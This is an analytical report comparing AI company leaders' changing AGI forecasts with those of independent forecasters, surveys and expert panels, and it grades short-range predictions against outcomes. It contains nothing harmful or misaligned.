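| Legg | October 2023: 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | November 2026: 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | Date kept, confidence up |
| Musk | March 2024: AI smarter than any person in 2025 | January 2026: by the end of 2026, or in 2027 | Slipped |
| Hassabis | May 2023: a few years, maybe within a decade | October 2026: two to three years | Brought forward |
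| Altman | May 2023: AI could exceed experts in most fields within ten years | October 2025: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Milestone replaced |
| Amodei | October 2024: "powerful AI" as early as 2026 | January 2026: as little as one to two years away | Earliest date slipped |

Only Legg's statements are probabilities for a fixed year. The others are ranges, targets or earliest plausible dates. Subtracting these from an independent forecast's median can exaggerate the gap.

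### Legg's 2028

Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, a forecast he had held since at least 2011. In December 2025, on Google DeepMind's own podcast, he gave the same odds for what he now called Minimal AGI. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50%, provisionally 65%.

A 65% chance over thirteen months implies a median date well before the end of 2027. If the risk is the same every month, the median falls in August 2027. That is only a few months earlier than "by 2028" if the phrase means the start of that year, but about sixteen months earlier if it means the end.

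Legg's milestone hardly changed, although the new label, Minimal AGI, sounds like a retreat. In 2023 he described AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, and Minimal AGI is almost the same. He added a second, harder milestone, full AGI, which also covers the most exceptional human achievements and which he expected some years later. The split doesn't seem to have made the 2028 date any earlier, but it makes the date easier to defend, because nobody can refute it by pointing out that AI has yet to match Mozart.

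### Musk and Amodei: the date moves with the calendar

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he expected AI to become smarter than people in five or six years. By March 2024 he thought it would probably surpass any single person in 2025, and all of humanity combined by 2029. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the 2025 forecast as missed. At Davos in January 2026, Musk predicted that AI would surpass any single person by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and all of humanity by 2030 or 2031. Both dates had moved one to two years later in 22 months, so each was about as far off as it had been in March 2024.

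Someone who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in any month should give the same expected wait each time they are asked, until it arrives. But they should also check whether they had that chance right. Musk had called the first milestone probable within 21 months. When those months pass without it, the natural conclusion is that the monthly chance was lower than he thought, so his expected wait should get longer.

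It is tempting to say the same of Amodei. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023 that something like human-level AI could be "two or three years" away. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, cites his remark at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all people at almost all tasks, again in two to three years. His estimates in order are:

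| When | Milestone | Amodei's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Seems like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour's conversation | Could be two or three years |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026, possibly much later |
| January 2025 | Better than almost all people at almost all tasks | Two to three years |
| February 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
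| January 2026 | Powerful AI | As little as one to two years, possibly considerably more |
| Early 2026 | A "country of geniuses" | 90% within ten years |

The 2023 milestone was far easier than the later ones. Amodei said at the time that an AI could pass for an educated person without being able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. He suspected that AI would cross all those thresholds within a few years, which points to roughly the late 2020s. So his giving the same wait twice doesn't show that his AGI date slipped by a year and a half.

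Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI slipped from 2026 to 2027 in the fifteen months between his two main essays. FutureSearch's chart also shows his forecast moving later over that period. He told Patel in early 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". The 2023 interview mostly supports him, though a year or two is a large margin for a forecast that is only a year or two away.

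It is less clear whether his latest plausible date moved. In February 2025 he thought the country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. A year later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, or by early 2036. If "almost certainly" meant at least 90%, this looks like a five-year delay. But the 90% is best read as a lower bound on his confidence, because he offered the ten-year figure as the weaker of two claims and said in the same exchange that he was claiming much less than he believed.

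Amodei attributed about half of the remaining 10% to events that could delay everything, such as turmoil at several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. The other half is for work that is hard to check, like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. For coding, which is easy to check, he expected AI to do whole projects in one or two years.

Patel objected that if AI really generalised, it wouldn't matter so much whether a task could be checked, since people learn both kinds. Amodei replied that models already carry over much of what they learn from checkable tasks to others. The same disagreement divides the forecasters who reacted to METR's Anthropic assessment. Setting aside only 5% for it seems low, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

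### Hassabis moves earlier

In May 2023 Hassabis thought AGI could be a few years away, maybe within a decade. In March 2025 he said five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035. By October 2026, according to Kanchwala's account of a *Wall Street Journal* profile, he had shortened his estimate to two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

The midpoint of his range moved about three and a half years earlier, from about September 2032 to April 2029. Because nineteen months passed between the two forecasts, his expected wait fell by five years.

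Most of that change seems to have come before the spring of 2026. According to the profile, Hassabis said earlier in 2026 that AGI was three to five years away. If he said it in January, his range was early 2029 to early 2031, compared with late 2028 to late 2029 in October. The midpoint of his estimated wait fell by a year and a half, but nine months of that was time that had passed. The near end of the range hardly moved, while the far end came more than a year closer. However, Kanchwala warns that other outlets reported longer windows from Hassabis in early 2026, at Davos and at a summit in India. If those reports are right, he changed his mind more during the year than this calculation suggests.

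Hassabis still defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so an easier definition can't explain the change. He has also proposed a test for AGI, the Einstein Test, that almost every physicist alive would fail. Developers would train an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test would be hard to run fairly because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models are trained on, so an AI might fail only because it had too little training data.

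A strict test also gives Hassabis grounds to reject a rival's claim to have reached AGI. It helps explain how he and Legg, who work at the same company, can give different dates without disagreeing. Legg gives a 65% chance of AI with typical human abilities before 2028, while Hassabis's date of 2028 or 2029 is for AI with all human abilities.

### Altman changes the milestone

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during the US presidential term that ends in January 2029. The same month, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and that AI agents might join the workforce that year. (The AI Forecast Ledger counts the claim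 about agents as a miss.)

In August 2025, around the release of GPT-5, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because people define it in different ways while AI's capabilities keep growing. That is a fair point, and the seventy-year difference between the AI Impacts survey's two milestones illustrates it well. The timing was also convenient, because GPT-5 had disappointed many people and a company that stops using the term can't be held to a date for reaching AGI.

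But on 28 October 2025 Altman gave more precise dates for two other, internal goals. OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said it might fail to meet them.

The new milestone should arrive no later than AGI, since a system that can do most valuable work can also do AI research. Altman's date for it, March 2028, is only ten months before the end of the presidential term, so the switch gained him little time. The new milestone is easier to defend because it covers a single field and OpenAI can test it on its own staff's work, but harder to defend because a specific month leaves less room for excuses than "this presidential term". Its weakness is that OpenAI will also judge whether it has succeeded.

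OpenAI's date is also no longer bold. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, a milestone that is probably at least as demanding as OpenAI's goal.

### "Powerful AI"

Amodei had replaced the term a year before Altman questioned it. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the definition of powerful AI from his 2024 essay. The system must

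- be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields;
- use every tool available to a person who works at a computer, with more skill than the most capable people in the world;
- work by itself for hours, days or weeks;
- control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, though it needs no body of its own;
- run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed;
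- let those copies work separately or together.

Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, is much harder to achieve than AI that matches an ordinary office worker, so a forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 should normally expect powerful AI later. Amodei's redefinition makes his forecast bolder. It also makes it harder to announce success too early, because a system that excelled at mathematics but wrote poor novels would not qualify.

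Some of the conditions are much easier to meet than others. Today's models already have most of the interfaces on the list, and running millions of copies depends mainly on having enough chips. Amodei expects computing clusters to be large enough by about 2027. A date around 2027 is therefore based partly on a forecast of hardware, which is easier to make than a forecast of intelligence.

Amodei hedges his date. He writes that powerful AI could be "as little as" one to two years away, which rules out almost nothing, especially since he adds that it could be considerably further away. He also writes that nothing in his essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". Yet in a passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he writes that if the exponential trend continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI beats people at essentially everything. He calls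 that continuation uncertain but supported by a decade of evidence. A headline that leaves out the condition makes him sound much surer than he is.

### More careful words, not later dates

Some evidence suggests that executives became more cautious. Altman played down the term AGI, Amodei and Musk moved their earliest dates back, and Hassabis was vaguer about the near future in 2025 than in 2023. Anthropic's June 2026 essay on AI that builds its own successor gives no date. Its timeline marks the step where AI starts doing this as "20XX?", and Anthropic writes that such self-improvement is "not inevitable".

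That caution fits 2025 much better than 2026. Most of the named forecasters also moved their dates later in 2025, so the executives weren't unusual. By the end of 2026, Hassabis had given a much earlier date than ever before, and Legg had given his highest odds yet. Even Anthropic's undated essay warns that self-improving AI could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

The leaders now separate milestones they used to treat as one. Legg distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI, Altman distinguishes research interns from researchers, and Amodei distinguishes coding from work that is hard to check. This makes their forecasts more informative, but it also means someone will be able to say AGI arrived on time whichever milestone is reached first.

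### Money, contracts and regulation

The obvious reason to distrust these dates is that investors will pay more for a share in a company that is three years from AGI than in one that is thirty years away. Quartz read *The Adolescence of Technology* partly as a "positioning statement", in which Amodei warns about a race that Anthropic is helping to lead and presents his company as the one that worries about it. Quartz was criticizing the warnings more than the dates, but the warnings would be much less urgent if his date were 2045.

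In early 2025, the company leaders who depended on outside investors gave earlier AGI dates. Altman and Amodei spoke of 2026 to 2029, while Hassabis, whose lab Google funds, said 2030 to 2035. That January, 80,000 Hours summarised company leaders' views as a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, though it found their definition unclear.

Fundraising may explain why some leaders start out more optimistic than others, but it doesn't explain well which leaders later changed their dates, or when. Hassabis moved his date more than three years closer without any new need to win over investors, although Google's shareholders presumably like the prospect of early AGI too. Legg first gave 2028 when DeepMind was a young company looking for funding, and kept that date for more than a decade after Google bought the company in 2014.

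Selection is probably just as important. Founders who were optimistic about AI from the start could be sincere and still biased, which would explain why their dates tend to be early even when they gain nothing from an interview.

A company's spending is partial evidence of whether its leader believes his own forecast, because acting on a wrong date can lose a lot of money. Patel asked Amodei why, if AGI was so close, Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power. Buying less doesn't prove that Amodei secretly expects AGI later. A company that borrows heavily to buy chips for 2027 could go bankrupt if its customers arrive in 2029, so even a leader who sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 has reason to plan purchases around a later date.

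OpenAI's contracts gave it a more unusual interest in how AGI was defined. Its original agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use, so OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft would gain from denying it. *The Information* reported in December 2024 that the two companies had defined AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits.

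OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract on 28 October 2025, the same day Altman announced his research targets. Under the new contract, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI. This made declaring AGI much less valuable to OpenAI. But Altman had questioned the term in August, when declaring AGI could still have benefited the company, so the contract doesn't easily explain his remark unless playing down AGI helped the negotiations.

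A leader's views on regulation are an even weaker guide to the year they will name. A leader could use an early date to ask for rules that burden smaller competitors, or to argue that governments should let companies race ahead of China. Amodei has an early date and wants limited rules now, with stronger ones if clear evidence of danger appears. Hassabis has a similar date but told the *Journal* that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". A week earlier, though, he had warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless safety standards rise.

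The leaders mostly cite trends as their reasons. In a 2017 document, Amodei argued that AI progress depends on only a few ingredients, chiefly computing power, the amount and variety of data, training time and a goal that can keep scaling. He told Patel that when he first saw language models improve this way in 2019, he thought the idea had a 50% chance of being right. He has become more confident since then because scores in reinforcement learning now also rise steadily with more training, on many kinds of task besides mathematics contests.

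Amodei also points to Anthropic's revenue, which grew from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. This growth appeals to investors and is good evidence that AI is useful, but it is weaker evidence about when AI will match the best people at everything.

The trends behind the leaders' forecasts are public, and independent forecasters have used similar ones to reach similar dates. This makes the leaders' forecasts hard to dismiss as salesmanship. Todd found that the leaders' short-range predictions were only a little too optimistic.

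### What Anthropic's staff expect

If early dates were mainly a sales pitch, the people who work with the unreleased models might privately disagree with their bosses. Anthropic surveyed its staff and the US public in August 2026, mostly with the same questions, and published the results on 16 October. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The sample sizes (1,334 staff and 10,980 adults) and the averages and growth figures below come from *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

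| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers) |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | over half | 5% (workers) |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% (those who use AI at work) |
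| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The typical employee's median date for a Nobel-level discovery is 2030 or earlier. This is a much easier milestone than Amodei's, since AI could make one great discovery without beating Nobel winners in most fields. The public answered before September, when AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, and might be more optimistic now.

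The staff seem a little more cautious about their own jobs than their chief executive, Amodei. If powerful AI arrived by 2028, it should be able to do nearly everything that people at a software company do at a computer by 2030, but the staff's average answer is 75%. Some may doubt that powerful AI will come so soon, while others may have been thinking of meetings, or of decisions they would want a person to make. Either way, employees who were simply repeating Amodei's most confident claims would have given a higher figure.

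However, Anthropic's staff aren't independent observers. They chose to work there, many presumably own shares, and they hear the company's view of the future every day. The survey is good evidence that belief in rapid progress extends well below the company's leadership, but it can't show that the belief is correct.

The growth figures deserve less weight. Sacher and colleagues got them by feeding people's answers into an economic model, and the largest part of the difference comes from beliefs about how much time AI saves. Even the public's answers imply 5.4% growth in 2030. Assuming rapid AI progress, the LEAP panel's median expert expected only 5% growth in advanced economies, and not until 2050. The model probably turns AI's abilities into economic output much faster than those experts think companies can.

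In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues interpret this to mean that staff and the public have similar ideas about how AI affects jobs but different experience of what it can do. That fits the 59% and 26% who say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less. But some of that difference must come from the work itself, because AI is best at writing software, and a nurse or an electrician could use the same model every day and gain far less.

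## Whose near-term predictions came closest

Nobody can yet check an AGI date of 2030 or 2050, but many of the people who give such dates have also predicted benchmark scores, revenues and products for 2025 and 2026. In October 2026 Todd compared the short-range predictions of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with the previous 18 months of progress. Almost everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and experts were somewhat closer. Company leaders mostly erred slightly in the other direction, as the advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

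### Forecasts and outcomes

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and made several formal forecasts there.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
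| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on the two benchmarks, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace of progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that steady progress can multiply a low score. If a model's score goes from 2% to 4%, an equally large advance later takes it from 10% to 20%, not 12%.

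The 94% score on FrontierMath is not quite comparable with the forecast. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Some of those errors presumably lowered earlier scores by counting correct answers as wrong. But the 40% score came before the update and was already higher than Todd's forecast for a year later.

In an October review, it is also easier to identify forecasts that were too low than those that were too high. Once revenue has passed $90 billion, a forecast of $90 billion for December looks too low, but nobody can call a forecast too high until the year is over. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

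### Mathematics

The biggest miss was in mathematics, where AI Impacts' 2024 respondents had expected AI to first solve a major open problem in about 2054. OpenAI released a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than they expected. Todd reports that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

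On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers.

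LEAP's experts had been slightly less pessimistic than AI Impacts' researchers. They gave a 60% chance of such a solution by 2040, which works out to only about 6% by September 2026 if the chance was the same every month. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

Events with a 6% chance do happen, so this result alone wouldn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated. The low forecasts for FrontierMath add to the evidence of poor calibration, but the two misses aren't independent, since the same improvement in mathematical ability caused both.

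Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts, quotes Schmidt as saying that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would likely emerge within a year.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the first 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament, the XPT. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

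| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

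Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by much more. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because superforecasters did better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters also expected less carbon capture than experts did, and the actual amount was far below both forecasts. Superforecasters may expect new technology in general to arrive slowly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for AI.

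Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule.

The ranking was similar in an earlier set of contests, in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated, and superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

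### *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events. For each quantity, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, so 50% means progress took twice as long as predicted. The overall figure was about 65% in February 2026. With more data, they raised it to about 75% in July, and the AI Futures Project's August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

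Individual results varied widely around the average. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%, so it rose about a fifth as much as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

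The time horizon prediction gets two grades because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as that graph predicted, but 104% as fast as in a central run of the model that was supposed to produce it. Which grade is fair depends on whether forecasters should be judged on the curve they intended or the one they published, which was the only one readers had.

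In *AI 2027*, full automation of coding leads to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought in February that slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it a little further.

The *AI 2027* team graded its own work, but it published the individual results and gave itself a figure below 100%, so obvious favouritism is a smaller concern than the reliance on quantities from benchmarks and company finances, which make up most of those graded. In Naam's comparison with internal company work, the scenario's 80% horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. On that comparison, *AI 2027* looks far too fast, although a benchmark horizon measures something different from a horizon for messy internal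 work.

### Company leaders' misses

In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and said it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. Seven months later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to many of its teams.

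Ryan Greenblatt concludes in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code had probably failed, even if it applied only to Anthropic. Greenblatt estimated from public remarks and private conversations that AI wrote about half of the code that staff merged into shared projects. Including single-use scripts would bring the share closer to 90%, but few people would read the prediction that way. Greenblatt expected reaching 90% to take nine to fifteen months instead, and was less troubled by this modest delay than by Amodei's failure to admit the miss plainly.

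Musk's misses are harder to excuse. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) recounts that two months after his March 2024 forecast for 2025, he was asked how long AGI would take and answered "Next year". During 2025 he said that superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". By January 2026 he was allowing for 2027, which he would have ruled out if he had truly been sure of 2026.

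Altman's forecast was softer: AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". This was right for programmers but not for companies in general. The AI Forecast Ledger lists it as another miss, and Intelligibberish gives it four out of ten because agents existed but most companies were still struggling to use AI beyond trials. Yet Lifland and Kokotajlo judged a similar passage in *AI 2027*, about AI working more like an employee in 2025, to be fairly accurate. They were looking at coding, where Anthropic's agent was already earning at a rate of over $500 million a year by September.

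The AI Forecast Ledger counts one hit among five settled forecasts, but this doesn't measure how often AI company leaders are right. It picks the "loudest" public claims, which are likely to be the boldest, and only three of the five came from company leaders. The Ledger also sets its own test for each claim. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The Ledger marked his prediction as missed because the number of radiologists grew. That growth is a fair way to judge his advice, but it is weak evidence about whether AI could read scans better.

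A more important company forecast is almost due. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected powerful AI to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027", according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. This forecast is firmer than those in Amodei's essays, and it concerns something close to AGI rather than an intermediate step.

### From short predictions to AGI dates

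Todd's rule for company leaders could mean two things for AGI. If their predictions come true up to a year late, however distant the event, a date of 2030 becomes 2031 at the latest. If events take up to three times as long as the leaders expect, the three years from now to the start of 2030 could become nine, and the date could slip to 2036. We can't tell which reading is right from predictions about the next six months.

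The best direct test of whether benchmark accuracy favours early or late AGI dates is Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* It draws on 421 people's predictions of benchmark scores, risk ratings and revenue for the end of 2025, made on questions the organisers had fixed in advance. Half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. People with later HLMI dates scored slightly better on the benchmarks than people with earlier ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Benchmark accuracy was therefore almost no help in judging whose AGI date to trust. Because so few participants expected HLMI after 2040, the survey provides little evidence about people who expect it in 2060.

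The survey also shows that an accurate median can hide large errors. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 24% in December 2024, while the survey was still open, and that this was already above the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement. Later respondents guessed somewhat too high, which nearly cancelled out the earlier low forecasts.

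A good score one year also doesn't guarantee one the next. Cotra, who came third in that survey, gave a median forecast in January 2026 of 24 hours for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By November, METR already estimated the newest models' time horizon at roughly a working week.

Which forecasters look most accurate also depends on the questions chosen. An older analysis on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, found that Metaculus users underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Forecasters in the 2025 survey instead underestimated revenue, expecting an annualised $16 billion from three leading companies when the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important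 problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The benchmark scores give some forecasters more reason to change their AGI dates than others. A superforecaster who gave a late date in 2022 because they expected AI methods to stall soon has lost that reason. Ege Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward AGI, so he could have predicted every score correctly and still kept his later date of 2040. Fast revenue growth is harder to reconcile with his view, though companies can pay a great deal for AI that speeds up their programmers and still need people for most other work.

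## Who moved toward whom

Since 2022, most forecasters who changed their AGI dates have moved toward the company leaders, while the leaders have moved much less. The gap is the independent median date minus the executive date, so each side's contribution is a matter of subtraction:

change in the gap = change in the independent date − change in the executive date

Suppose the median date in a survey of researchers moves from 2060 to 2047, while an executive's date moves from 2030 to 2028. The gap shrinks from 30 years to 19. The researchers' change narrowed it by 13 years, and the executive's widened it by 2. If the executive's date had moved to 2032 instead, the gap would have shrunk to 15 years, and anyone who looked only at the gap might have credited the researchers with the 2 years of narrowing that came from the executive.

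### The gap for each group

Calculating the gap fairly requires the same kind of date from both sides at two points in time. Among the company leaders, only Legg comes close to providing this. His median stayed at 2028 until December 2025 and had moved to 2027 by November 2026. For automated AI research, Altman's target of March 2028 is the best match. Kokotajlo's earlier date for that milestone comes from Lifland and colleagues, who report that in August he gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A negative gap means that the independent forecaster expected the milestone sooner than the company leader did.

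| Forecaster and milestone | Independent date | Executive date | Gap | Where definitions differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, HLMI, 2022 to 2023 | 2060 → 2047 | Legg: 2028, unchanged | 32 → 19 years | HLMI includes physical work; Legg's AGI covers typical cognitive tasks |
| AI researchers, FAOL, 2022 to 2023 | 2164 → 2116 | Legg: 2028, unchanged | 136 → 88 years | FAOL includes physical work and every occupation |
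| Metaculus, strict question, spring 2022 to December 2026 | 2057 → 2030 | Legg: 2028 → 2027 | 29 → 3 years | The strict question includes robotics |
| Lifland, TED-AI, July 2022 to April 2026 | 2050 → 2033 | Legg: 2028, unchanged | 22 → 5 years | TED-AI matches top experts; Legg's AGI matches typical people |
| Kokotajlo, TED-AI, December 2022 to April 2026 | 2027 → 2029 | Legg: 2028, unchanged | −1 → 1 year | As for Lifland |
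| Kokotajlo, SAR, August to November 2026 | end of 2028 → 2027 | Altman: March 2028, unchanged | 9 months → −3 months or lower | Similar milestones, but Altman's date is a company target |

Wherever the gap narrowed, it did so entirely because independent forecasters moved their dates toward those of company leaders. Kokotajlo is the exception on AGI, because his date was already earlier than Legg's in 2022 and he then moved it later. His date for automated research has since gone from later than Altman's to earlier.

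The researchers' rows depend on how the survey's organisers combined the answers. Adamczewski's pooled date of 2073 would make the gap with Legg 45 years in 2023, but there is no matching figure for 2022, so we can't calculate how much that gap changed.

Superforecasters and expert panels have no earlier and later forecasts that can be compared fairly. In the 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, the superforecasters' median was 2060. The LEAP superforecasters' unconditional median is about 2054, which looks like a six-year move toward the executives. But the same comparison takes the experts from 2046 to 2057, which would mean they moved eleven years away while language models were improving quickly. The experts' median is probably later because LEAP's milestone is much harder than the tournament's four tests. The only year that both Samotsvety forecasts cover is 2100, and the government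 reports give no medians.

Musk and Amodei narrowed the gap from their side by moving their earliest dates one to two years later, closer to any outsider whose later date had not changed. Hassabis moved earlier and passed the Metaculus crowd. In early 2025, the crowd's strict median was April 2030, 29 months before the midpoint of his range, September 2032. By October 2026, the crowd's median had moved seven months later and his midpoint 41 months earlier, which put his midpoint 19 months before the crowd's median.

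A gap in years also shrinks when both sides expect a shorter wait, even if the ratio between their waits stays the same. In the spring of 2022, Metaculus users expected to wait about six times as long for their milestone as Legg did for his. In December 2026 the ratio was still about five, with waits of 40 months and roughly 8. This suggests that much of the old disagreement about speed remains, though the gap in years matters more to someone planning a career or a law.

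Median dates can also exaggerate a disagreement. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. But Kokotajlo's chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is only somewhat over 50%, against Erdil's 20%, and the two agreed that this wasn't a huge difference, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. One piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it isn't would move Erdil from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 50% (1 to 1).

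### Shared evidence, deference or inside evidence

Outsiders may have moved because they watched the same public models improve as the executives did. They may instead have given weight to what company insiders said, or obtained evidence from inside a company. The new agreement adds support for the dates if both groups studied the same evidence and reached similar conclusions, since each is then some check on the other's reasoning, but not if one group simply adopted the other's date.

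Public evidence best explains the early movement. Much of the Metaculus forecast's shift to earlier dates came in 2022, when no outsider had audited any company's research speed, and the surveyed researchers moved after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Individual forecasters' reasons are easier to trace. In January, Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, above the long-run trend's somewhat less than 20, because the trend might have sped up. By 5 March, after METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative. Cotra works at METR, but the measurements were public and the argument didn't rely on Anthropic's claims.

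Recent progress also surprised the LEAP panel. In Wave 8, the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the progress the panel expected by the end of the year had happened with more than seven months left. Most panelists had probably answered by then, so the panel's AGI date of 2050 can hardly reflect that result.

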